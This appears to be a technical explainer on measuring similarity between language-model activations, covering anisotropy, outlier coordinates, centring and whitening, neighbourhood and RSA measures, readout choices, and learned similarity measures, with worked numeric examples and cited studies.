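Anisotropy makes similarity harder to measure, but it isn't necessarily a defect in the model. Holmström and colleagues trained models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. The two model families that did best, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic.

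### A few coordinates can decide the score

One coordinate caused the whole problem in the worked example, and something similar happens in real models. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) found in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* that coordinate 557 of BERT's 768 held the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors they examined. They linked such outliers to information about a word's position in the text. When they trained a similar model, RoBERTa, without position information, the outliers disappeared, although this model was also very bad at predicting words.

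To measure how much each coordinate matters, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between random words. In layer 11 of XLNet, another model of that period, one coordinate accounted for 99.6%.

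A large but nearly constant coordinate pushes every cosine towards 1, while the other coordinates still determine the order of the pairs. A coordinate that varies a lot is worse, because it determines the order itself. Timkey and van Schijndel checked for this by deleting the top coordinate and recomputing the cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so a single coordinate had largely determined which words counted as similar. Euclidean distance had much the same problem.

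These coordinates had much less effect on the models' predictions, which barely changed when the coordinates were set to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The coordinates' values depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. This is a concern for the last-token readout, since the booking request ends in a question mark and its paraphrase in a full stop.

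More recent models have massive activations, which are values several orders of magnitude above the normal range in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Sun and colleagues traced them in the Llama and Qwen families. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, a block in layer 7 creates them and blocks in the last two layers cancel them. They occur mainly on the first token or other tokens with little meaning, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026).

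The last-token readout should therefore mostly avoid massive activations, but averaging over all tokens includes them. Suppose that the first token has a value of 10,000 in one coordinate and all other tokens have values near 0 there. The average in that coordinate is about 1,000 for the ten-token booking request, 909 for its eleven-token paraphrase and 500 for a twenty-token prompt, so all three averaged vectors point in nearly the same direction. Leaving the first token out of the average would solve this problem. Subtracting a collection mean would not, because the largest remaining difference would then reflect prompt length.

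Many models expect a special marker at the start of a text, and leaving it out can change their activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the marker is present. Removing it also makes the models' predictions worse, so it seems better to keep the marker in the input and exclude its vector from the average.

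### Correcting the activations

Centring subtracts the mean vector μ of a collection of activations from each activation x, giving x − μ. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this and other corrections on four sets of human similarity ratings for pairs of words, using BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Centring brought the cosines closer to the ratings in most models. It failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates varied so much that they still determined the cosine.

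The result of centring depends on the collection of prompts used to compute the mean. If every prompt in it asks for a restaurant table, subtracting the mean removes whatever those requests have in common. If the collection has only two prompts, with activations a and b, centring turns these into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, whose cosine is −1 however similar a and b were. The mean should therefore come from a large and varied collection, preferably one that doesn't include the test prompts.

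**Clipping outliers.** Luo and colleagues clipped the activations of BERT and RoBERTa by setting outlier coordinates to zero, which made the activations point almost evenly in all directions. They then used cosine to decide whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. Clipping also improved averaged sentence vectors. The gain in accuracy is small for such a large change in geometry, so low anisotropy is a poor guide to how well a measure captures meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses a milder form of clipping, which moves values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles to those limits.

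**Standardising.** This correction also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how much the coordinate varies across the collection:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 0.99, and the cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) is −0.98, almost entirely because of the first coordinate. Suppose these vectors come from a collection whose mean is zero, and the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 while the others have 1. Standardising then makes the first coordinate count only as much as each of the others, and the two cosines become 0.5 and 0.

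Standardising worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Before standardising, the final layers matched human ratings much less well than the middle layers did. Afterwards they did about as well or better, so they must already have contained the information about word meaning. All of this evidence concerns single words, whose vectors were averaged over hundreds of contexts.

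**Whitening.** Standardising treats the coordinates separately, so it can count the same information twice. Suppose that two coordinates always agree and reflect wording, while a third reflects meaning. The booking request is (1, 1, 1), the paraphrase (−1, −1, 1) and the carpentry request (1, 1, −1). The cosine is −0.33 for booking and paraphrase and 0.33 for booking and carpentry, because wording has two votes. Whitening removes such correlations:

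y = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where the covariance matrix Σ records how every pair of coordinates varies together. In the example, whitening merges the two wording coordinates into one, and both cosines become 0. But if the two coordinates differed slightly because of noise, whitening would stretch that noise until it varied as much as meaning does. It also needs plenty of data. With fewer prompts than coordinates, Σ has no inverse and the formula doesn't work without some adjustment.

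*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) reviews the evidence on correcting sentence embeddings. Early studies found that whitening improved scores on semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks, but later critics argued that it partly overfits to these tasks and harms performance on others. The paper also tests corrections together with different ways of combining token vectors on eight STS tasks. The best combinations improved every model's scores. With them, even a model that gave each token a random vector scored close to BERT.

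That last result suggests that a higher STS score may not mean a measure captures meaning better. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so their averages can only reflect which words two sentences share. A correction may therefore raise agreement with human ratings just by making the cosine a better count of shared words. Such a measure would still place the carpentry request closest to the booking request.

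These corrections all rely on means and variances rather than human ratings, and high variance doesn't show that a direction is important. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. A probe, a small model trained on the activations, could not identify the language of the text from those two directions but was 96–99% accurate with the rest. A learned similarity measure can instead fit the weight of each direction to human ratings.

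### Comparing neighbours instead of scores

Another way to deal with inflated cosines is to ignore their values and keep only the order. Neighbourhood measures ask which items are closest to each item in one set of activations, and whether the same items are closest in another set. The two sets might come from two layers, from two models, or from sentences and their paraphrases. Wolfram and Schein used the average share of common neighbours:

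mutual k-nearest neighbours = (1 / (kN)) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|.

Here N is the number of texts, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k texts closest to text i in sets A and B. The text about ice climbing has seven of its ten neighbours in common between two models, so it contributes 0.7 to the average.

This score gives no credit for near misses. A text that drops from 10th to 11th place counts the same as one that drops to 2,000th. Acevedo and colleagues use ranks instead:

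similarity = 1 − (1/N²) (Σ r^B of nearest neighbours in A + Σ r^A of nearest neighbours in B).

For each sentence, we find its nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank in B. We then do the same in the other direction and add up all the ranks.

To try this on four sentences, suppose each activation is a single number. In set A, "Book a table", "Reserve a hotel room", "Boil an egg" and "Fry an egg" have activations 0, 1, 5 and 7. In set B, their paraphrases have activations 0, 3, 4 and 7, in the same order.

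| Sentence | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Hotel | 1 | Hotel | 1 |
| Hotel | Table | 2 | Boil | 2 |
| Boil | Fry | 2 | Hotel | 2 |
| Fry | Boil | 1 | Boil | 1 |

Each column of ranks adds up to 6, so the similarity is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. With four sentences, the highest possible similarity is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5, the lowest is −0.5, and unrelated sets average 0. The maximum for N sentences is 1 − 2/N, which is very close to 1 for the roughly 2,000 sentences that Acevedo and colleagues used.

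Because the formula depends only on the order of distances, shifting a whole set of activations should not affect it. Acevedo and colleagues present this as an advantage over cosine. But before measuring distances, they rescale every activation to length 1, and for such vectors

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

Ranking by distance is then the same as ranking by cosine, so a shared offset can still affect the result. The effect may be small in practice. Holmström and colleagues used a neighbourhood measure of how much tokens from different languages mix, scored from 0 to 1. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average across 21 models.

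Neighbourhood measures have two drawbacks for the three-prompt question. They score whole sets of activations, so they don't measure how similar the booking request is to its paraphrase. They also don't reflect absolute distance, since every sentence has a nearest neighbour even if nothing in the collection resembles it.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two complete tables of similarities:

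1. Choose n items, such as prompts.
2. Fill one table with the model's similarity for every pair.
3. Fill a second table with similarities from another source, such as human ratings.
4. Correlate the n(n − 1)/2 matching entries, counting each pair once.

The two sources can have vectors of different sizes, or no vectors at all. *From Associations to Activations* builds such tables for a shared list of words, one from the cosines between a language model's activations and another from the cosines between 300-dimensional word vectors.

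The numbers in the next table are invented, with human ratings above the diagonal and cosines below it. The fourth prompt is "How do I boil an egg?"

| | Booking | Paraphrase | Carpentry | Egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Booking** | – | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Paraphrase** | 0.90 | – | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Carpentry** | 0.94 | 0.89 | – | 0.3 |
| **Egg** | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two pairs, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94. The score is high even though the model gets the most important comparison wrong. This problem gets worse with more prompts. If 100 prompts consist of 50 requests and one paraphrase of each, only 50 of the 4,950 pairs are paraphrases, so a model can score well just by separating prompts about tables from prompts about eggs.

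RSA also needs a table with a rating for every pair of prompts. STS-B cannot fill this table because it only has ratings for separate pairs. Collecting five ratings for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 prompts would take 24,750 judgments. The entries in the table are not independent, because each prompt appears in 99 of them, so a significance test should shuffle whole prompts instead of individual entries.

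An RSA based on cosine also has cosine's weaknesses. Timkey and van Schijndel discuss an earlier RSA study in which GPT-2's middle layers reflected human expectations about who caused an event, while the final layers did not seem to. Their results suggest that outlier coordinates can hide information in final layers, so those layers may still have encoded the expectations.

### What each readout compares

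All of these measures start from one vector per prompt, and the readout determines what that vector can show. Let h₁, …, h_T be the activations of one prompt and g₁, …, g_S those of another. The dot product of their averages is

(1 / (T · S)) Σₜ Σₛ hₜ · gₛ.

Averaging therefore compares every token of one prompt with every token of the other, which makes 110 comparisons for the booking request and its paraphrase. The formula doesn't use the tokens' positions. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius give the example of "dog chased human" and "human chased dog", which have identical averages if each word has a fixed vector. A language model's activations also depend on the preceding words, so averaging them loses only some of the information about order.

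Joining places the vectors of several tokens end to end, which keeps their order. The dot product of two joined vectors is h₁ · g₁ + h₂ · g₂ + …, so each token is compared only with the token in the same position. If the three words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the two sentences about the dog have a cosine of 1 after averaging and 1/3 after joining, because only "chased" is in the same position in both.

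Joining requires the same number of tokens from every sentence. Acevedo and colleagues used the last six tokens to study sentence structure and the last three to study meaning. They found that joining brought out shared structure and averaging brought out shared meaning. With three tokens, the booking request would contribute "two", "tonight" and a question mark, and its paraphrase would contribute "and", "me" and a full stop, so joining would compare "tonight" with "me".

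Because the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector, two prompts that call for the same next word may have similar last-token vectors. For example, "Book my usual table" and "Cancel my usual table" could both lead to a reply that starts with "Sure". The last token's vector also seems to summarize long texts less well. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that, as sentences get longer, performance falls more with the last token's vector than with averaging.

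Averaging activations across tokens has a different weakness, because early tokens in a language model cannot use information from later ones. One remedy is to repeat the prompt, so that tokens in the second copy have access to the whole first copy. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* finds that blocking this access makes STS scores much worse.

The readout can determine whether a model appears anisotropic. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a model that carries a running summary of the text, called its state, from one token to the next. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics, the average cosine between final states was 0.9999. When each sentence was represented by the average of its token outputs instead, the average cosine was 0.453.

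Researchers can also change the input to get a better summary vector. One method for BERT inserts the sentence into a template of the form "This sentence means …" and takes the activation at the blank. This can improve the match with human ratings, but the activation then shows how the model represents the sentence when it has to state the meaning, which may differ from how it represents the same sentence as an ordinary prompt.

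## How well unmodified activations match human judgments

*DySem* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared cosine similarities from ten language models with human ratings on seven semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets (STS 2012 to 2016, STS-B and SICK-R). The same model can match the ratings poorly or very well, depending on how its activations are read out.

### Sentence ratings and three readouts

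The table gives the average Spearman correlation over the seven datasets for two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

| What the cosine compares | LLaMA3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the sentence's tokens | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Last token of a "means in one word" template | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DySem's chosen coordinates, English template | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DySem's chosen coordinates, translated templates | 0.80 | 0.81 |

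Both models do badly with the simplest readout, averaging the activations. On STS-B alone, their correlations are 0.46 and 0.30, whereas averaged word vectors reach 0.69. A language model also starts from a vector for each token, so it would be surprising if its activations had lost that much information about the sentence. More likely, the average mixes useful activations with others that mainly help predict the next token, and a few large coordinates may then dominate the cosine similarity.

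The second readout wraps the sentence in a template, *This sentence: "…" means in one word:*, and takes the activation at the final colon. Without the template, two sentences can have close last-token activations just because similar words are likely to follow them. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a CEO calling a deal done and a surgeon calling a procedure done.

The template makes this weakness useful, because the natural next word after the colon is one that sums up the sentence. Sentences with similar meanings should therefore produce similar activations. For the booking request and its paraphrase, that word might be "reservation", and for the carpentry request "furniture". But if "request" is the most likely word for all three, their activations could be similar just because all three are requests.

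DySem adds a way of choosing coordinates. It relies on the idea that a sentence keeps its meaning in translation while its wording changes:

1. Translate the sentence into several languages and put each version in the template.
2. At the last token of each version, add up the attention updates from all layers, leaving out the token's embedding and the MLP updates.
3. Find the coordinates that are positive in every language and keep the 1,024 with the highest averages, or all of them if there are fewer.
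4. For a pair of sentences, combine the two lists of coordinates and compute the cosine on those coordinates alone.

Suppose the vectors have four coordinates. The booking request is (2, 5, 3, −1) in English and (2, −5, 3, −1) in French, and the carpentry request is (2, 5, −1, 3) in English and (2, −4, −1, 3) in French. The second coordinate changes sign with the language, so DySem drops it. It keeps the first and third for the booking request and the first and fourth for the carpentry request, then compares the two requests on all three of these coordinates. The cosine between the English versions falls from 0.59 to −0.14.

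In real models, the choice of coordinates matters far more than their number. Choosing 1,024 coordinates at random gave an average correlation of 0.53 across the ten models, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 for the two versions of DySem. Using only the attention updates also worked better than using the full activation in 61 of 70 combinations of model and dataset, perhaps because attention is the only part of the model that can carry information from the sentence to the colon.

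DySem involves no training, but human ratings influenced it. Zheng and colleagues ranked the candidate languages by their STS scores and set the number of languages separately for each model. Three of the four DySem scores in the table also come from comparing averages over all the translations. For the fourth, the 0.77 for LLaMA3.1-8B, the translations determine which coordinates are used, but the values come from the English sentence.

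### Does a template still test the original prompt?

A model that receives only the booking request never computes the vector at the template's final colon. But whatever that vector contains about the request must come from the activations at the request's own tokens, and the template probably changes those very little. Only the opening words, *This sentence:* and a quotation mark, can affect them, because the words "means in one word" come after the request.

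The template's correlations of about 0.7 are therefore good evidence that the activations of an ordinary sentence contain most of what is needed to match human ratings, but weak evidence that similar prompts have activations close together. This is because the model applies all its layers to the sentence to produce the vector at the colon, under an instruction that specifies which aspect to compare. The template is in effect a readout with billions of parameters, although nobody fitted them to similarity ratings.

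DySem moves even further from the original prompt, because it requires a translator and up to twelve model runs per sentence. The low scores from averaging are more direct evidence on whether unmodified activations are close, but they may reflect the averaging more than the model.

### Word triplets

Single words largely avoid this problem because they have only one or a few tokens. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues) used 2,539 triplets from an existing dataset, each with an anchor word and two candidates. At least 17 people had judged which candidate was closer in meaning to the anchor. The paper counted the candidate whose centred activation had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's as the model's choice. The model's score was the share of its choices that matched the human majority. Guessing would score 50%, and the average rater agreed with the majority 82% of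 the time.

The 32 models had between 270 million and 9 billion parameters. At their best layers, the models with only basic training scored 59–82%, and the instruction-tuned models, which were also trained to follow requests, scored 77–82%. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates a model's score, but probably by no more than a point or two, since the standard error of a score near 80% is only 0.8 points with this many triplets.

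Activations can match the majority about as often as a typical person does. Many of the triplets are easy, however, such as whether "watermill" or "fingerlike" is closer to "waterwheel". On some harder triplets, all the models without instruction tuning disagreed with a clear human majority. Most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", and "lint" over "dishwasher" as closer to "dryer". These models gave the opposite result both times. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people's choices sometimes reflect association, while the models' results more often reflect type, but they had too few examples to establish this. People were asked which word is "closer in meaning", which allows either reading.

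The cosines also reflected human uncertainty poorly. If activations were arranged as people see the words, one candidate's cosine should be clearly higher when raters agree and only slightly higher when they are split. The correlation between the difference in cosines and rater agreement was below 0.4 in every model.

Linhardt and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models the same question in words, so a model's activations can be compared with its own answers.

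| Instruction-tuned model | Match with majority, activations | Match with majority, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 83% |

The two smallest models in the table answered no better than chance, and little of this is due to unusable replies, which made up at most 4% of the total. Their activations contained information about similarity that their answers didn't reflect. Linhardt and colleagues raise the possibility that the score from activations is roughly an upper limit on the score from answers. But they also tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, and the larger one scored 80% with its answers and only 71% with its activations. Such a model can work out a comparison over many tokens, so the activations for single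 words may not show the similarity. These two models were also specialised for mathematics, which could explain the low score from activations.

Some models scored much higher after instruction tuning. The Qwen2.5 family rose from 66–67% to 78–80%, and Minitron-4B from 59% to 78%. Part of the improvement may come from the input format instead of the tuning. The instruction-tuned models received each word inside a chat format, while the others received the word alone, with a start marker only if the model required one. Without a start marker, a one-token word is the first token of the text, where massive activations mainly occur. In the chat format, other tokens come before the word.

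### Meaning, grammar or shared words

Agreement with human ratings doesn't show what makes two activations close. Sentence-BERT, a small encoder trained to compare sentences, averages 0.75 on the same seven STS datasets, but a model of the same type scored only 0.15 on the adversarial pairs of STS3k.

Acevedo and colleagues tried to separate meaning from grammar in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They had chatbots write roughly 2,000 sentences of six to ten words, along with sentences that matched each one in meaning or grammar.

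| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | We must carefully observe the rules |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care |
| Grammatical twin | We can barely see the stars |
| Translation (one of six) | Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas |

A grammatical twin has the same sequence of parts of speech as the original but an unrelated meaning, and on average they share only about 10% of their words. The paraphrases use a different sentence structure. The other translations were into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian and Turkish, and a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 sentences in each language.

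The researchers compared the originals with each matched set using their rank-based measure of shared neighbours, which has a maximum of about 1. Originals and grammatical twins scored above 0.7 in every layer when the readout joined the last six tokens, and above 0.4 when it averaged them. Originals and paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle layers, with the clearest drop at the last layer. Mismatching the sentences reduced all these scores to about 0.

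The translations followed almost the same profile as the paraphrases and scored slightly higher. Shared vocabulary within each language could produce this result, so it doesn't prove that the middle layers represent meaning rather than wording. A sentence about rules has no words in common with its Spanish translation, but the measure compares the sentences' neighbourhoods, not the sentences themselves. Two English sentences with "rules" will usually have translations with "reglas", so they could be neighbours in both languages because of their wording.

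*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares the activations of English sentences with those of their translations and of unrelated sentences in the other language. The activations are more similar for translations, and the difference is largest in the middle layers. Shared words can hardly explain this, because a sentence and its translation have few words in common apart from names and numbers.

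#### Removing the meaning or the grammar

Acevedo and colleagues then built a vector for each sentence's meaning and another for its grammar. The meaning vector T is the average activation of the six translations, in which the features of any one language should partly cancel out. The grammar vector S is the average over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, in which the meanings should cancel out. To remove the meaning vector from a sentence's activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along T:

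x − ((x · T) / ‖T‖²) T.

If x is (3, 4) and T is (2, 0), then x · T is 6 and ‖T‖² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The researchers removed the grammar vector in the same way. As a control, they removed the vector of an unrelated sentence or grammatical pattern to check whether removing an arbitrary direction would have the same effect.

Removing the meaning vector made paraphrases much less similar, mainly in the middle layers, and the control had a smaller effect. Grammatical twins remained about as similar as before. Removing the grammar vector had a less specific effect, because it also made paraphrases less similar. This makes sense if grammar contributes to meaning, for example by showing which noun is the subject.

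Two further tests measured these effects. In one, a classifier had to identify which of 96 grammatical patterns a sentence had. In the other, the researchers ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to a sentence and counted how often the right one was in the top three. The table gives the results for each model's best layer.

| Vector removed | Pattern identified, DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase found, DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase found, Qwen2-7B | Paraphrase found, Gemma-3-12B |
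|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Own meaning vector | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Unrelated meaning vector | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Own grammar vector | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated grammar vector | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

In DeepSeek-V3, plain cosine similarity between centred activations identified a sentence's paraphrase 85% of the time, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that sentences with the same meaning have activations close together. Removing the grammar vector raised the figure to 90%, so some wrong sentences had been closer than the right one because of similar grammar. Puzzlingly, the same removal lowered the rank-based similarity between paraphrases. The two tests differ, since one looks for a sentence's own paraphrase and the other compares whole neighbourhoods, but the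 researchers leave the discrepancy to further study.

Without its meaning vector, a sentence could still be matched to its paraphrase 66% of the time, so one direction per sentence captures only part of the meaning. Together, the meaning and grammar vectors accounted for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues also note that chatbots wrote the sentences, that none was longer than ten words, and that the experiments did not test whether changing these vectors changes what the model writes. There were also no human ratings, so the results cover sentences designed to match, not degrees of similarity.

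#### Competitors with almost the same words

The paraphrase search leaves out the hardest cases: prompts like the carpentry request, which use nearly the same words as the original but mean something different. Almost all the wrong answers were on a different topic, so a measure could succeed by recognising the topic.

*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) includes such competitors. It compares questions with paraphrases and with nearly identically worded questions about a different person or thing. The competitors had an average lexical similarity to the original of 0.61, against 0.51 for the paraphrases, yet the paraphrases' activations were significantly closer to the original's in Euclidean distance. This is encouraging, but the gap in lexical similarity was much smaller than in the example of the booking request, its paraphrase and the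 carpentry request. Replacing one person with another may also change the activations a great deal, because the model has to draw on different facts.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even models trained for semantic similarity perform poorly when two texts share most of their words but differ in an attribute or a relation. Instruction tuning and similarity training raise scores on standard tests but do not necessarily fix this. The failures peak in the middle layers, where scores on general tests of meaning stay nearly constant.

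Acevedo and colleagues found the clearest signs of meaning in the same part of the network. Despite the apparent conflict, the two results can both be true, because they involve different comparisons. A middle layer could separate a sentence about rules from one about stars very well and still fail to separate two sentences about rules that differ in one important word.

### From sentences to whole prompts

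A prompt often combines an instruction with a text to work on, and there is little evidence on how the two interact. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) placed different instructions around the same texts. They used five templates for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying topics and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested five templates made of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and the texts alone.

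They expected a relevant instruction to make the activations more useful for its task. For example, a question about sentiment should help separate positive film reviews from negative ones. To test this, they trained a probe on the activations for each template and measured its accuracy on the task.

The templates had no consistent effect. With BERT, every template, including the random words, improved the detection of toxic comments and the judgment of film reviews. With GPT-2, templates made both worse. RoBERTa's results varied between datasets. Sometimes an instruction for the wrong task improved results while the right one worsened them.

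The instructions changed how the model represented the text, but only when the model processed the two together. When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy computed a vector for the template separately and averaged it with the text's vector, the differences between templates disappeared.

Differences in set-up may explain why these findings don't match the large benefit of the "means in one word" template. Most of the instructions in this study came before the text, and the main readouts averaged over tokens. The one-word template ends where the model has to produce the summary, and the readout uses that position. An instruction may therefore help most when the readout is taken just as the model is about to carry it out. The study also used small models from 2018 and 2019 with no instruction tuning, which Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy give as a reason not to generalise to larger ones. It measured probe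 accuracy, not similarity, so it doesn't show whether adding the same instruction to two prompts makes their representations more similar.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) comes nearer to that question with an experiment on current models. Guda wrote 224 short questions in 14 groups of 16. The questions in each group have the same meaning and the same one-token answer, but they differ in the wording of the question, the wording of the limits on the answer, the output format and whether irrelevant text comes first. The groups cover arithmetic, logic, facts and language, and 11 of the 14 have answers such as "yes" or "false".

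Guda took the activation of each question's last token and removed the direction associated with the token the model was about to predict. Guda then split the rest of the activation into directions along which the 224 questions varied a lot and the thousands of remaining directions. Guda measured grouping with Cohen's d, the difference between the average cosine within groups and between groups, in standard deviations.

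Questions from the same group were much more similar than questions from different groups along the directions with the most variation, which numbered effectively about four. Across eight models, Cohen's d was between 0.47 and 1.35 before instruction tuning and between 1.55 and 1.91 after it. After tuning, rewording a question had almost no effect on its activations along these directions. In the remaining directions, the grouping reversed in most models, and questions with the same meaning were slightly less similar than questions with different meanings.

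If this reversal is real, a cosine over the whole activation combines a small part that groups prompts by meaning with a very large part that works slightly against that grouping. But both halves of the result call for caution. Versions of one question share many words, so the grouping could reflect vocabulary as well as meaning. Guda also chose the high-variation directions using the same 224 questions. Since these are versions of 14 distinct questions, the directions of greatest variation are likely to be the ones that separate those 14.

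The reversal could come partly from the same procedure. If removing the high-variation directions removes all differences between the group averages, then what remains of the 16 activations in a group, measured from the overall average, sums to zero. Sixteen vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/15 with one another, while vectors from different groups average 0. Questions with the same meaning would then look slightly less similar than questions with different meanings, even if the remaining directions had nothing to do with meaning. Guda treats the reversal as an open puzzle that none of the experiments explains. Choosing the directions on one set of questions and measuring similarity on another would help settle it.

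### What layer, readout and model size change

No fixed layer depth works for every model. For the word triplets, agreement with people rose steadily through the first two-thirds of OpenELM-1.1B but had two peaks in Gemma-2-2B. For paraphrases, scores were high across a broad range of inner layers in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7B, while in Gemma-3-12B they peaked much earlier and then dropped to their lowest point. Average cosine similarity does not help find the right layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports that this average between different prompts hardly changes from layer to layer in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, even though a text's nearest neighbours can change completely. A researcher has to test every layer, and should choose the best one on different pairs from those used for the final score.

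The choice of readout had the largest effect on how well activations matched the sentence ratings. Changing only the readout raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.39 to 0.69. Small details of the template also matter. Two alternatives to the one-word template raised LLaMA2-7B's average from 0.70 to 0.72 and 0.75. Combining layers can also help. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, DySem's best score was 0.76 with the attention update of a single layer and 0.80 with the sum over layers.

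**Model size.** Within the range tested, larger models' activations did not match human judgments better. Among models without instruction tuning, OpenELM-450M, one of the smallest, scored best on the word triplets. Qwen2-7B found paraphrases more often than DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly 100 times as many parameters. Size mattered much more for models' written answers.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect either. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the word triplets rose from 66% to 79% with instruction tuning, but its score on the sentence ratings barely changed, going from 0.40 to 0.42 with averaged tokens and from 0.74 to 0.73 with the one-word template.

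## How to train a similarity measure on activations

A learned similarity measure can give the coordinates of an activation different weights, where plain cosine treats them all alike. Suppose that activations have only three coordinates, for topic, request and wording:

- Booking request: A = (1, 1, 3)
- Paraphrase: B = (1, 1, −3)
- Carpentry request: C = (1, −1, 3)

All three vectors have length √11. The dot product is 1 + 1 − 9 = −7 for A and B and 1 − 1 + 9 = 9 for A and C, so the cosines are −0.64 and 0.82. Wording has the largest values and outvotes the other two coordinates. A weighted dot product corrects this by multiplying each term by a weight:

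s(x, y) = w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + w₃x₃y₃.

The weights (1, 2, 0) double the contribution of the request and remove that of the wording. They give s(A, B) = 3 and s(A, C) = −1. Each prompt scores 3 with itself, so dividing by the weighted lengths gives cosines of 1 for A and B and −0.33 for A and C.

Training has to find such weights from human judgments. Suppose that people's ratings, on a suitable scale, are 3 for A and B and −1 for A and C. Two ratings are too few to determine three weights, and (1, 0, −2/9) fits them as well as (1, 2, 0) does. But the weights (1, 0, −2/9) ignore the request and count different wording as a sign of similarity. They give the booking request, A, a similarity of −1 to itself and 3 to a reworded carpentry request, D = (1, −1, −3). The weights (1, 2, 0) give A and D a similarity of −1.

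A rating for A and D would expose the mistake. A rule against negative weights would too, because (1, 2, 0) would then be the smallest weights that fit both ratings. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so the choice of training pairs and the limits on the measure matter even more.

### Five kinds of measure

**One weight per coordinate.** This is the measure in the example, extended to all d coordinates:

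s(x, y) = Σₖ wₖxₖyₖ.

Weighting the coordinates works only if they separate what matters from what doesn't. Suppose the model instead stores the sum and the difference of request and wording. The prompts become A = (1, 4, −2), B = (1, −2, 4) and C = (1, 2, −4). On both new coordinates, A is closer to the carpentry request C than to its own paraphrase B, so no set of non-negative weights can rank the paraphrase higher. Real models probably mix features across coordinates in this way. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) finds that linguistic features occupy a small number of directions, but that these directions mostly don't line up with single neurons.

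**A low-rank linear map.** A matrix M with r rows turns each activation into a vector of r numbers, and the measure is the distance between the results:

d(x, y) = ‖Mx − My‖.

In the mixed example, M can keep the topic and add the other two coordinates, which cancels the wording. A and B both become (1, 2) and C becomes (1, −2), so the distance between A and B is 0, and C is 4 away from both. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) splits a map like M into a rotation and one weight per rotated coordinate. Several tasks can then share the rotation, with separate weights for each task.

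**A full matrix.** This form multiplies every coordinate of x by every coordinate of y and gives each product its own weight:

s(x, y) = xᵀWy = Σⱼ Σₖ Wⱼₖ xⱼyₖ.

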